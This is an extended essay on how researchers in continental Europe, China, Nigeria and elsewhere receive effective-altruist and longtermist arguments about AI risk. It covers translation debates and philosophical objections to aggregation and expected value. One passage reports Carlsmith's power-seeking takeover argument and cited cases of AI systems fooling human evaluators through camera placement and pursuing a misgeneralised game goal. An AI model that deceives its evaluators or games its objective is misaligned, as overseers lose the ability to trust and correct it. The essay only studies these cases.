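# How researchers in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America receive effective-altruist and longtermist arguments about AI risk

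## The effective-altruist and longtermist case for AI risk, premise by premise

Many of the earliest arguments that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity came from a few overlapping movements, mostly in Britain and the United States. Their members combined claims about AI with a particular kind of moral philosophy, and readers elsewhere have usually encountered the two together. Researchers in continental Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America have sometimes accepted both, and sometimes taken the danger seriously while rejecting the philosophy.

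### The movements and their terms

Utilitarianism, the oldest of the ideas involved, is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham stated it in its classic form in 1789, and John Stuart Mill established the name with his book *Utilitarianism* in the 1860s.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources, and acts on the answer. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates the name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. He defines EA as a project, not a moral claim, so a person can take part without believing that anyone has a duty to give. He treats the movement's equal concern for everyone's well-being as a tentative working assumption. However,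 philosophers and political theorists usually trace EA's inspiration to utilitarianism, according to Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. A critic may therefore think that rejecting utilitarianism is enough to refute EA, and a member may reply that the objection does not apply.

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 to discuss how to reason well. Its members made many of the early arguments about dangerous AI. No single person coined the community's name. The community has always overlapped with EA. Yudkowsky, for example, used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the vote.

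Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for any threat that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny. Bostrom listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability and placed a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He imagined a machine that is given a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked in the process.

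MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 for the claim that effects on the very long-run future are what matter most about our actions. He then decided that most people would find this too strong and gave the word a milder meaning, that making the distant future go better is one of the main moral priorities today. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) also uses the milder sense. The original claim is now called strong longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) states it precisely as a thesis about the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. According to the thesis, every option in these decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The paper counts the far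 future as starting about a century from now.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Put together, these ideas yield a case for working on AI:

1. Everyone's well-being counts equally, including that of people who do not yet exist.
2. The value of an act is the total well-being that could result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.
3. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive today.
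4. Human extinction would forfeit the value of all those lives.
5. Advanced AI is one of the leading causes of extinction in this century.
6. Reducing the risk from AI therefore deserves priority.

The last step also requires that money or work spent now can lower the risk, an assumption that popular versions often leave out.

Greaves and MacAskill measure the good that money can do today by insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate the number of future people. If humanity lasts a million years, in line with other mammalian species, and ten billion people live in each century, the total is 10¹⁴, a hundred trillion. Settling other planets or creating conscious software would make it far larger, and the largest scenario outweighs all the others in a probability-weighted sum. A 0.01 per cent credence that biological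 humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives on its own. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust such scenarios.

They describe two dangers from AI. A superintelligent system might take control to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian state that built one first might use it to make its rule permanent. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent over the coming century, well under the 1 to 10 per cent that they attribute to expert judgement. They assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent such a catastrophe in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these assumptions, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate, or a hundred lives on their smallest.

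The smallest estimate, 10¹⁴ future people, is the most relevant for readers sceptical of space settlement. On that estimate, $100 spent on further asteroid detection saves 0.00003 lives and $100 spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics saves 0.02, both fewer than the same sum spent on bednets. Only AI safety spending still saves more lives than bednets. Yet Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their figure of one catastrophe averted in a hundred is a guess.

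To see how much future people add to the argument, suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that 10¹⁶ more will live if humanity survives, and that a project lowers the probability of extinction. The expected number of lives saved is the number of people multiplied by the reduction in probability.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
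|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

Suppose the project costs $1 billion. With the smaller cut in risk, a donor who counts only people alive today would pay $125,000 per life saved. She would do better to buy bednets, which would save 250,000 people for the same money. If she also counts future people, the project costs ten cents per life saved, and she should fund it instead of bednets. With the larger cut, she would pay $12.50 per living person saved, so she should fund the project whether or not she counts future people.

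The same calculation with Greaves and MacAskill's own figures for AI gives a result in between. Their $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would save an expected 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each, or about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Replacing their cautious 0.1 per cent probability of catastrophe with the 10 per cent that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020, with everything else unchanged, lowers the cost to $125. Whether AI deserves priority for the sake of people now alive therefore depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is and how far money can prevent it, neither of which is a question of moral theory.

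In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case entirely on the interests of people alive today. They combine Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI (a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a century, times a 20 per cent chance that it ends in existential catastrophe) with 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. This gives at least a 17 per cent chance, over a hundred years, of an event that kills five billion people or more. They calculate that an average American has about a 1 per cent risk of dying in such an event in the next decade, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis should spend much more on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. They add that a government following the longtermist argument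 would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

Their inputs are judgements, and they call those on AI the most speculative. The main published estimates they cite on AI date from 2020 to 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They also warn that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of the questions changed slightly.

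Still, their chapter makes clear that two views appear together but can be held separately. One is that AI is dangerous, which is a claim about machines, companies, governments and probabilities. The other is a philosophical package of impartial maximising, expected-value reasoning and longtermism. A longtermist may think engineered pathogens are the greater threat, and a parent with no moral theory may fear AI for her children's sake.

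### Who denies which premise

Some people reject equal concern for everyone because they think family, neighbours or compatriots have a stronger claim on them. An article on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, describes a volunteer at a local charity for homeless people who could do more good elsewhere. She is either mistaken about the general good, or less impartial than she thought and more committed to particular people. Many moral traditions would call that partiality a virtue. Economists who discount future well-being object only to extending equal concern across time. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one three-millionth of a life today.

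A different set of people object to adding up value and weighting it by probability, including philosophers who deny that many small benefits can outweigh one grave harm. The Conversation asks whether a 1 per cent chance of helping a trillion people is better than the certainty of helping a billion. Its expected value is ten times higher, but many people would still refuse the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument could do without most of its other evaluative assumptions, but concede that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to it. Within EA, one member whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed, who gave mostly to malaria charities, described large expected values as "kind of like magic numbers". Several continental European philosophers object to this style of reasoning altogether.

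Doubts that the future will be vast come largely from philosophers who accept the framework and check its calculations. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that writers on the subject have overestimated the value of reducing the risk. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity could expect about ten more centuries and some 10¹¹ lives, a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. A longtermist who thinks the present is very dangerous therefore also has to believe that the danger will pass, or give some weight to scenarios in which it does.

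Some philosophers accept that the future could be vast but deny that losing it would be bad. Thorstad (2026) lists their reasons in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: creating happy people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, or our descendants might suffer, or wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. The first reason removes most of the right-hand column in the table above but does not change the middle column, because it still counts the deaths of eight billion living people.

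Thorstad takes the steps of the AI argument from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, that agents with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look acceptable, that some agents with unacceptable goals will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Technical sceptics doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070. Thorstad himself objects to the step about seeking power. He grants that power would help an agent with almost any goal, but money would help him too, and he does not rob banks because he also cares about other things. The argument requires an agent so indifferent to the consequences that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity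 in pursuit of its goal.

He supports this by asking the language model GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that current models understand instructions better than the machines in older thought experiments, though a chat reply is weak evidence of what an agent would do once it had the means to act. Shulman and Thornley cite less reassuring cases. One system exploited the camera's position to convince human evaluators that a robot hand was doing its task. Developers trained another to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end, and it kept running to the right when they moved the coin.

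Critics also dispute the final step, from what would be best to what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are high enough, ordinary moral limits and permissions matter little by comparison, and people should choose the best option. Andreas Mogensen rejects that principle in *Staking Our Future*. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the circle that produced the argument. Mogensen was one of the seventeen people who named effective altruism, and David Thorstad, another critic, edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves.

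### What counts as evidence of reception

Survey results depend heavily on wording. In 2017, MacAskill reports, 56.5 per cent of 1,843 respondents in a survey of the EA community called effective altruism a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent called it an opportunity. Two years earlier, when respondents could also answer "both", 42 per cent did so and only 21 per cent chose obligation. MacAskill treats the 2017 results as only suggestive because anyone could choose to take part. Agreement can also require little commitment, since respondents lose nothing by affirming that people in the distant future matter as much as we do.

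Experiments give better evidence about causes, because a researcher who randomly assigns people to different wordings of a message can tell whether the wording changed their minds. Psychologists have also built scales of utilitarian attitudes that they can use in many countries. But judging an imaginary rescue is quite different from forming a view on AI policy. A published argument gives the full reasons for a position and shows that at least one careful person holds it, but not how many others do.

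Interviews, memoirs and forum posts can explain why somebody joined or left the movement, but they come only from people who were willing to talk. Taillandier and colleagues drew on 46 interviews about EA, existential risk and transhumanism from the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. Those are the movement's centres, and people there can say little about how its ideas were received in Lagos or São Paulo.

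The geographical labels are also imprecise. Britain is a European country and one of the two homes of effective altruism, and Taillandier and colleagues describe the movement as a transnational complex that spans the United States and Europe. "European" in discussions of its reception therefore usually means continental Europe. "Continental philosophy" is a tradition with followers in Britain and America, while many philosophers in Germany or Sweden work in the same analytic style as Greaves and MacAskill. "Non-Western" is even looser, since it groups China, which builds frontier AI systems, with countries that only import them, and rich Singapore with poor Malawi. Latin Americans may count as Western by language and religion but not by income. Location doesn't determine a person's training or contact with the movement either, since a Kenyan researcher may have studied at Oxford, and effective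 altruists had already held conferences in Nairobi and Hong Kong by 2019. Income, country and philosophical training can each influence a reader differently, so a finding about "non-Western" opinion should at least name the countries it covers.

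## The view that the ideas are universal and only their presentation fails

Some organisers of effective-altruist groups believe that the movement's ideas could appeal to people anywhere. When readers outside Britain and the United States reject the ideas, these organisers blame the presentation. They think a sceptic in Berlin or Beijing has usually rejected a distorted version of effective altruism, such as a clumsy translation or a newspaper's caricature.

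Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018) supplied much of the evidence for this view, though its subject was when and how to translate. People misunderstand the movement even in English. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on careers that do the most good. It had said many times that "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, is usually not the best option, yet many people still thought this was its main advice. The Chinese philosopher Mozi was urging universal concern around 400 BC, so equal concern for everyone is not peculiar to Oxford. When a survey asked members how they had joined, the most common answer was a referral from someone they knew, and the media had played a comparatively small part. That suggests a patient explanation from a friend works better than an article, although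 friends also tend to share values already.

### Todd's argument against quick translation

Todd had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic conversational Chinese and had helped to promote EA in the West. He advised organisers to delay most translation, and to delay longest where language, culture and politics differed most. He thought French was relatively safe, and would have left Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic until last.

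His main worry was "lock-in". Websites and articles stay online and first impressions are hard to shift, so an organiser who gets the message wrong harms years of later work. In China, government censorship is an added risk.

He also thought the ideas were very hard to translate. The first Chinese version of "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied a great deal of self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One proposed translation of "existential risk" differed by a single character from the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. A commenter on Todd's post passed on a Chinese screenwriter's view that even American writers with fluent Mandarin often flop in China, because they build their plots around a battle between good and evil, while Chinese audiences expect balance, imbalance and a return to balance.

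Some of the difficulties Todd lists involve more than wording. Western introductions to EA focus on charities in Africa, but Chinese donors rarely give abroad, and the government has banned foreign non-profits from raising money in the country. Todd takes this as a reason to choose other examples. The rarity of giving abroad could also mean that fewer Chinese readers share the premise of equal concern for distant strangers, although the ban and lower incomes might explain it just as well.

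Todd's third reason was that the English texts were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 introduction to the movement, concentrates on donations and global health. By 2018 Todd and his colleagues thought that careers and policy often mattered more than donations, and that global catastrophic risks and emerging technologies were more urgent than global health. Translating the best-known book would therefore have introduced readers to the wrong priorities. This reason concerns the ideas rather than their presentation, because the movement's priorities had changed. A reader could be persuaded by the 2015 book without agreeing that AI deserves priority.

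Finally, he argued that mass publicity is a poor way to spread complicated ideas. He supposed that a committed member might put in ten times as much effort as a casual one, for instance by donating 20 per cent of income instead of 2 per cent, and use that effort ten times more effectively. One such person would then achieve as much as a hundred casual ones.

Todd proposed building a local movement from scratch instead of relying on translation. He asked readers to imagine what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese. Organisers would begin with conversations and small events among friends, existing members who speak the language, and their contacts. Once the group had around 100 people, it could draft written material and test it on them. It would publish only after much testing, preferably books and podcasts rather than short articles.

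Todd's evidence for lock-in is weak. His examples of lasting damage come from Britain and America, where the movement grew anyway and later changed its priorities. He does not describe a country where a bad first translation stopped a movement from forming.

### Outreach in German

German comes closest to such a case. An organiser who drew on the experience of the Effective Altruism Foundation in Germany and Switzerland replied to Todd that he was broadly right. *Doing Good Better* and a book on EA by the philosopher Peter Singer had appeared in German, while much of the more advanced material existed only in English. Journalists then came to interviews with questions about charitable donations. The members they interviewed knew the newer thinking but needed a lot of media experience to steer the conversation elsewhere. The organiser found it hard to correct the belief that EA means donating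 to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator.

The impression that EA is mainly Singer's philosophy put into practice was also very difficult to counter. Many articles about EA quoted his views on infanticide. Singer, a utilitarian at Princeton, has long defended ending the lives of newborns with some very severe conditions. *Peter Singer disinvited from philosophy meeting in Germany* (2015), a post on the American biologist's blog Why Evolution Is True, reported that the organisers of a philosophy conference in Cologne withdrew his invitation that year over these views. A follow-up, *Disability activists call for Peter Singer's resignation* (2015), traced the decision to a recent interview in a Zürich newspaper and complained that Singer's position is far more nuanced than many of his critics claim.

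Better wording would have helped only in part. Some critics may have misread Singer, but others understood that he thinks killing an infant can sometimes be right and objected to that view, in a country whose Nazi government had murdered disabled people under the name of euthanasia. Infanticide is not part of MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, so an organiser can fairly call the association misleading. But Singer reaches his conclusions about newborns and charity by similar reasoning about well-being, so someone who distrusts that reasoning can consistently distrust a movement he helped to inspire.

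By 2022 journalists had turned from donations to the far future, and their coverage was no more favourable. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists in its index *Effective Altruism in German* two posts from that year by a translator who uses the name "constructive" and had spent three months, at about ten hours a week, putting longtermist texts into German. A search for "Longtermism" on the German web found no explanation of the idea by its supporters, but it did find two articles in major newspapers that portrayed the idea as unrealistic and potentially dangerous. The translator, who had not yet published the texts, judged German coverage of longtermism mostly negative and expected that a good introduction and a page of answers to common questions would make favourable coverage much more likely, though not certain.

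The translator also paid 32 people in Germany, through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to rate possible German names for longtermism. On a six-point scale, *Zukunftsschutz*, "protection of the future", scored 4.4 and the English word 4.0. The survey's description mentioned protecting future generations, which may have favoured *Zukunftsschutz*. Most respondents agreed with the idea itself, but quite a few took it to be about the environment, and a commenter noticed that the description never mentioned the more philosophical claim that a person's position in time should not affect their moral worth. Respondents had therefore endorsed something close to ordinary sustainability, so an attractive name can win support for a weaker thesis than the one in dispute.

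### Replies from other organisers

David Moss, who had studied local EA groups, answered Todd that most of his reasons applied to mass publicity rather than translation. Moss knew leaders of small groups who wanted texts in their own language only for their meetings. Without such texts, members had to struggle through the English or do without. He argued that if *Doing Good Better* was out of date, the solution was to write a better English book, which groups could then translate. He also saw a tension in Todd's proposal, because someone who worries about distorting the ideas should prefer careful translations to new texts written by people around the world. Todd replied that in practice people translated material and then shared it widely, and that groups could work on translations on the side as they grew.

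Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd about starting with a few people, but suggested that professional translators prepare a small set of core texts, because ideas rarely stick without something in writing. Wang acknowledged, as an argument against translation, that the first recruits in China would probably be elite students and urban professionals who read English easily. Wang also doubted that private conversation was the safe option there. Friends who had worked in China as missionaries ten years earlier said that the police monitored them closely and sometimes harassed them.

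A Czech organiser, who had just published a history of his own group, thought delay might not be worthwhile. His model was a very short message in the mass media, a few translated articles, and conferences for the rest. He wrote that waiting has drawbacks because the people able to start a group lose patience, and they can also do machine-learning research, found companies or leave the country. He asked how outsiders were supposed to build the connections Todd recommended. On his academic income alone, attending a conference in Oxford would have cost more than he had available to spend in a month, even with the large fee discount the organisers offered. He also suspected that people in the movement's centres took imperfect English for a lack of intelligence and discounted universities outside Britain and America. He added that new countries might develop better versions of effective altruism,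 which could spread back to the core.

Todd answered that the Czech group had followed his advice to some extent, since it began with native speakers who already knew the English-language material. He thought more contact with the English-speaking community beforehand might have led to even better results, and guessed that most of the group could read English. He asked how accurate the press coverage had been and whether the group had put off anyone important. The organiser thought the coverage was reasonably good, with one exception. He agreed that the group had put some people off but declined to discuss it in public.

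Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation that funds EA work, sided with the translators. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* accepts Todd's caution for politically sensitive languages but rejects waiting any longer to translate into French, Spanish or Japanese. It compares a translator to a miniature copy of the author who can pick the best essay out of a hundred. By November 2023 the foundation had made about 40 grants totaling some $950,000. It then stopped funding part-time translators, citing its own limited staff, and invited full-time teams to apply. In a small Portuguese pilot, one reviewer compared translations without knowing who had produced them and found that bilingual effective altruists did no better than professional translators. That is slight evidence against Todd's belief that good translation requires a deep understanding of EA.

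By January 2022, Todd thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries that are culturally close. He said the movement should expand into new languages by first building a capable native-speaking team and then investing heavily in it. His charity, 80,000 Hours, followed with German texts. Its *Translations of our content* dates the German article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe to March 2023.

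### Longtermism in Nigeria

Adebayo Mubarak's *Longtermism and Global AI Governance* (2025) offers better evidence of the ideas' wide appeal than any translation programme. Mubarak, who helps build the EA community in Nigeria, discovered longtermism through MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and discussions with Nigerian members. He was struck by the simple claim that people today can shape the lives of generations they will never meet. It seemed especially apt in a country where, he writes, institutions often struggle to plan even a decade ahead.

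He uses the theory to reach a conclusion its founders seldom stress, that anyone who cares equally about future people should care a great deal about how Africa fares. Africa will have close to 2.5 billion people by 2050, over a quarter of the world's population. He wants longtermists to train policymakers in poorer countries in AI governance, to help bodies such as the African Union set up councils on long-term technological risk, and to give these countries real influence over global AI rules. He considers the objection that scarce money should go where the leading laboratories are, and concedes that the laboratories would matter most if a dangerously misaligned system appeared tomorrow. But if AI transforms societies gradually, which he says many experts think more likely, then who governs it and who benefits matter just as much. His argument therefore depends on a prediction about the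 speed of AI progress as well as on moral theory.

Yetunde Ajayi, who had attended an EA conference in Abuja and shares many of the movement's principles, replied that longtermism felt "too confined to that intellectual circle" and often seemed to put the distant future ahead of urgent present needs. She feared it could do harm in regions with poverty, unemployment and fragile infrastructure. Mubarak agreed that longtermism can sound detached as a purely philosophical ideal, but said that stronger institutions reduce harm now and make societies more resilient later. He added that nobody in the Global South can talk about the year 2500 without feeding and educating people in 2025.

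Mubarak's answer is sensible, but it changes more than the presentation. Strong longtermism puts the far future first even when it conflicts with present needs, whereas Mubarak recommends projects where the two do not conflict. Ajayi could support all of Mubarak's proposals and still reject strong longtermism.

### Telling presentation from content

If presentation were the only problem, people who had read an accurate account in fluent language would object less than people who knew the ideas from newspapers, and their remaining objections would mostly concern things that effective altruists do not believe. Well-informed readers would object just as much, and to particular premises, if the problem were the content. Mogensen and Thorstad work in English alongside the people who devised the arguments and still dispute particular premises, so poor presentation cannot explain all the disagreement.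 An organiser can still make a narrower claim about differences between countries, that equally well-informed readers in Munich, Lagos and Manchester would accept the ideas at about the same rate.

Existing figures on outreach cannot show whether this view is right. A 2017 study of local groups found that the groups whose events drew the most newcomers were all outside the English-speaking countries, and that few of those newcomers became members. Discussing the study with Todd's other readers, Moss pointed out that a newcomer in London can easily find websites and further meetings, while one elsewhere may find nothing in their own language. He acknowledged that some places may simply be less receptive. Groups in Britain and America rarely held such events, so he had nothing to compare them with.

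A better test would be an experiment that randomly assigned readers in several countries, including Britain, to a newspaper's description, a faithful translation or a text by a local author, then checked that they understood it. Researchers would need to ask about each premise separately, because someone may accept that AI is dangerous and still deny that future people come first. If a gap between countries persisted among readers who understood the text, or if agreement fell as the description became more exact, that would be evidence against the organisers' view. Without such a test, the theory of lock-in is difficult to refute, because an organiser can blame any failure on a first impression from years before.

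The local text would also have to keep the same premises, or its success would show only that people like a different idea. One participant in the discussion of Todd's post welcomed that possibility and thought EA should improve its ideas by learning from the people it was trying to reach.

Some people may accept the ideas and stay away for other reasons. Wang found the movement Western more in its social life than in its intellectual sources. The crowd struck Wang as argumentative and overconfident, and professional opportunities arose at house parties and on hikes. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on bringing countries like Nigeria into AI governance, blames fellowships, think tanks and funding networks that others built without Africans. These complaints don't concern the argument's premises, and a better translation wouldn't address them. To measure how common such cases are, researchers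 would have to ask people who left or never joined whether they agree with the ideas.

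## Continental European philosophers' objections to longtermist reasoning

Philosophers writing in German and French discussed the end of humanity decades before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". Their readers can therefore reject longtermism and still have strong reasons to fear extinction. Longtermism's continental critics mostly cite its founding papers in English, so poor translation explains little of their disagreement.

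### Extinction without maximising

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who fled the Nazis and later settled in Vienna, made the atomic bomb one of his main subjects. Individuals had always been mortal, but after Hiroshima humanity as a whole could be killed. He attributed people's calm about this to the "Promethean gap" between what humans can make and what they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but nobody can picture or mourn that many deaths. Yudkowsky wrote about the same failing in a 2007 post containing the phrase "effective altruist". He concluded that people should trust the numbers over their feelings, whereas Anders wanted them to stretch their imagination until they felt an appropriate fear.

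In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas asks people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. When forecasts conflict, they should give more weight to the bad one, and they should never gamble with the whole of humanity, however great the prize. Jonas denied that unborn people have a right to be born, because something that does not exist has no claims. He thought the duty to ensure that there will be people is owed to the idea of humanity, so he could forbid risking extinction without adding up anybody's well-being. Julian Müller, a doctoral student in practical theology at Tübingen, finds the substance of Bostrom's definition of existential risk already in Jonas's book.

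Jean-Pierre Dupuy, an emeritus professor at the École polytechnique in Paris, drew on both men for what he calls "enlightened catastrophism". In *Penser les événements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) credits Jonas with an ethics that makes preserving a habitable future an absolute imperative. He also imagines descendants who look back and judge that we acted too late. He thinks people often know that a disaster is possible without believing it. He proposes picturing the disaster as a fixed part of the future, in an image repellent and credible enough to make people prevent it.

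Treating a disaster as fixed in order to prevent it looks paradoxical, since a disaster that people prevent was never fixed. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) quotes Jonas's answer that people prophesy doom to stop it from happening, so a prophet's mistake may be to his credit. Dupuy does not think collapse is certain. In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, Declerck and Macraigne describe how he accuses Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who write about the collapse of industrial civilisation, of closing off the future. Pierre Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, argues that whether thinking about catastrophe moves people to act depends on whether they place it in the future or believe it has already begun.

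Dupuy also ranks outcomes differently from the longtermists. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he suggests that we should perhaps fear a long worsening of present evils more than a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, because people can adapt to terrible misery and oppression. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers permanent tyranny, but not centuries of misery from which humanity later recovers.

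Jonas's ban on wagers would stop any AI project that credibly risked extinction, even one that promised to cure every disease. Someone who reasons by expected value would compare the probabilities and might go ahead. But the ban is little help when every option carries some danger, and a foundation could not use it to divide its money between AI and pandemics. Judging which threats are credible also requires estimating probabilities.

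### Whether possible people have claims

Jonas's remark that the unborn make no claims is the starting point for an objection to the longtermist sum:

1. Moral duties are owed to particular people, who could complain if others neglected them.
2. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of them can complain.
3. Many people's claims do not combine into one larger claim, because nobody experiences the total.
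4. The lives that extinction would prevent therefore cannot outweigh the claims of people alive today.

As Moreno (2022) points out in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, the longtermist argument depends on adding up welfare across individuals, and the German philosopher Weyma Lübbe has defended a rigorous refusal to do so. The view that different people's claims cannot be combined goes back to a 1977 paper by the American philosopher John Taurek.

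In *'Philosophische' Kritik am Effektiven Altruismus*, Anton Leicht illustrates the point about people who never exist with a case from a German seminar. A woman who wants a child learns that if she conceives now, she will have twins but suffer severe pain and stays in hospital, while if she waits six months, she will have one child and an easy pregnancy. Few people think she must conceive now for the sake of the extra child. In *The brief life of longtermism (& 2)*, on Mapping Ignorance, a science site run from the Basque Country, the reviewer likewise doubts that preferring a world with more reasonably happy people implies a duty to create as many people as possible.

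Whether a donor should prefer AI safety to bednets depends largely on whether one adds up the benefits or compares them person by person. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, $100 given to AI safety saves a hundred of 10¹⁴ future lives, which raises each future person's chance of living by one in a trillion. If the same $100 bought bednets for about forty people, each one's risk of death would fall by roughly one in 1,600. Adding up the benefits favors AI safety by a factor of 4,000, while comparing the most that any one person stands to gain favors bednets by a factor of about 600 million.

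The best longtermist reply comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A government's energy policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. If the policy leaves the land poisoned two centuries later, the people living there then would not have existed without it and may be glad to be alive. None of them can complain that it made them worse off, yet most of us think the policy was wrong. Some moral reasons therefore do not depend on anyone having a complaint.

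Longtermists can add that the person-by-person comparison would rule out too much. Spending $100 on AI safety work would also give each of the eight billion people now alive only a one-in-a-trillion chance of benefiting, so under this rule the work would not be justified even for their sake. The rule would nearly always favor helping a few people in serious danger over public measures that slightly reduce a risk for everyone.

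These replies show that complaints cannot be the whole of morality, but they don't show that the absence of a happy life is as bad as a death, which the longtermist arithmetic assumes. Either way, we still have a weaker duty to the future. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles allowing it. D. Valeska Martin, writing in German, thinks this theory might provide a convincing ethics between generations. Deliberation can in principle include future people's claims in the same way as those of our contemporaries. That gives us a reason not to leave them a ruined world, but not obviously a reason to ensure they exist.

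### Ethics as calculation

In UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present* (2023), published by the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, Yannick Fritz rejects adding up well-being across people. He argues that total utilitarianism values people only for the well-being they contain, so a planner can replace one life with another or sacrifice a minority to increase the total. Fritz objects that a person's life matters to her because it is hers, and that she cannot treat her projects and loyalties as one entry among billions. He takes the point about minorities from the American philosopher John Rawls and the point about projects from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He adds, following the German ethicist Konrad Ott, that a theory which counts only individual lives has no place for cultures or communities.

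Fritz thinks utilitarianism fits naturally with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, because if lives are units of value, a computer running trillions of happy minds looks like an enormous achievement. Longtermists speak of fulfilling humanity's potential, and he asks when people will stop serving that potential and begin to live it.

Fritz misreports one of Greaves and MacAskill's figures. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but he gives it as 0.001 per cent, which is the reduction in risk that their $1 billion would buy. The error does not weaken his objection, which would apply to any figure.

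Leicht shows how expected value can mislead even someone whose figures are right. A being offers you a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling your stake and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. Each round has a positive expected value, so on a naive calculation you should play for ever. After ten rounds the expected stake has grown by 22 per cent, but the chance of having anything left is about one in 840. Leicht says that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major funder of effective altruism, would have played this game and in effect did. He then offers the obvious defence, that a full calculation would include the indirect costs of ruin. This leads him to a more serious worry, that by choosing which effects to include, someone can reach many different recommendations and deceive others or himself.

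A utilitarian can answer Fritz that well-being matters because it is good for the people who have it. Utilitarians add it up so that each person counts equally, and a health ministry that refused to count would let more patients die. Longtermists also need not be utilitarians. In *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking*, an effective altruist posting as kbog (2020) argues that Bostrom's case requires some adding up of value and a very valuable future, but is compatible with various non-utilitarian views about how to treat people now.

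That answer works for the milder kind of longtermism, because someone who respects rights and keeps her promises can still give her spare money to AI safety. But strong longtermists cannot use it if they agree with Greaves and MacAskill that ordinary moral limits matter little when the stakes are high enough, because Fritz wants to protect those limits.

### Acting across millennia

In *Dreaming in millennia* (June 2026), the Munich historian Roland Wenzlhuemer attacks the premise that people today can deliberately influence the distant future. His argument is mostly about knowledge. He argues that we can act for the sake of a distant outcome only if we can trace a causal path to it. In complex systems, we can infer less and less about later states from present conditions, and research cannot close the gap because information grows scarcer the further ahead we look. He supports this with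 a paper by Amanda Askell and Sven Neth, who conclude that even a person with no preference for the present has strong reasons to concentrate on near-term effects, because those are the ones she can estimate.

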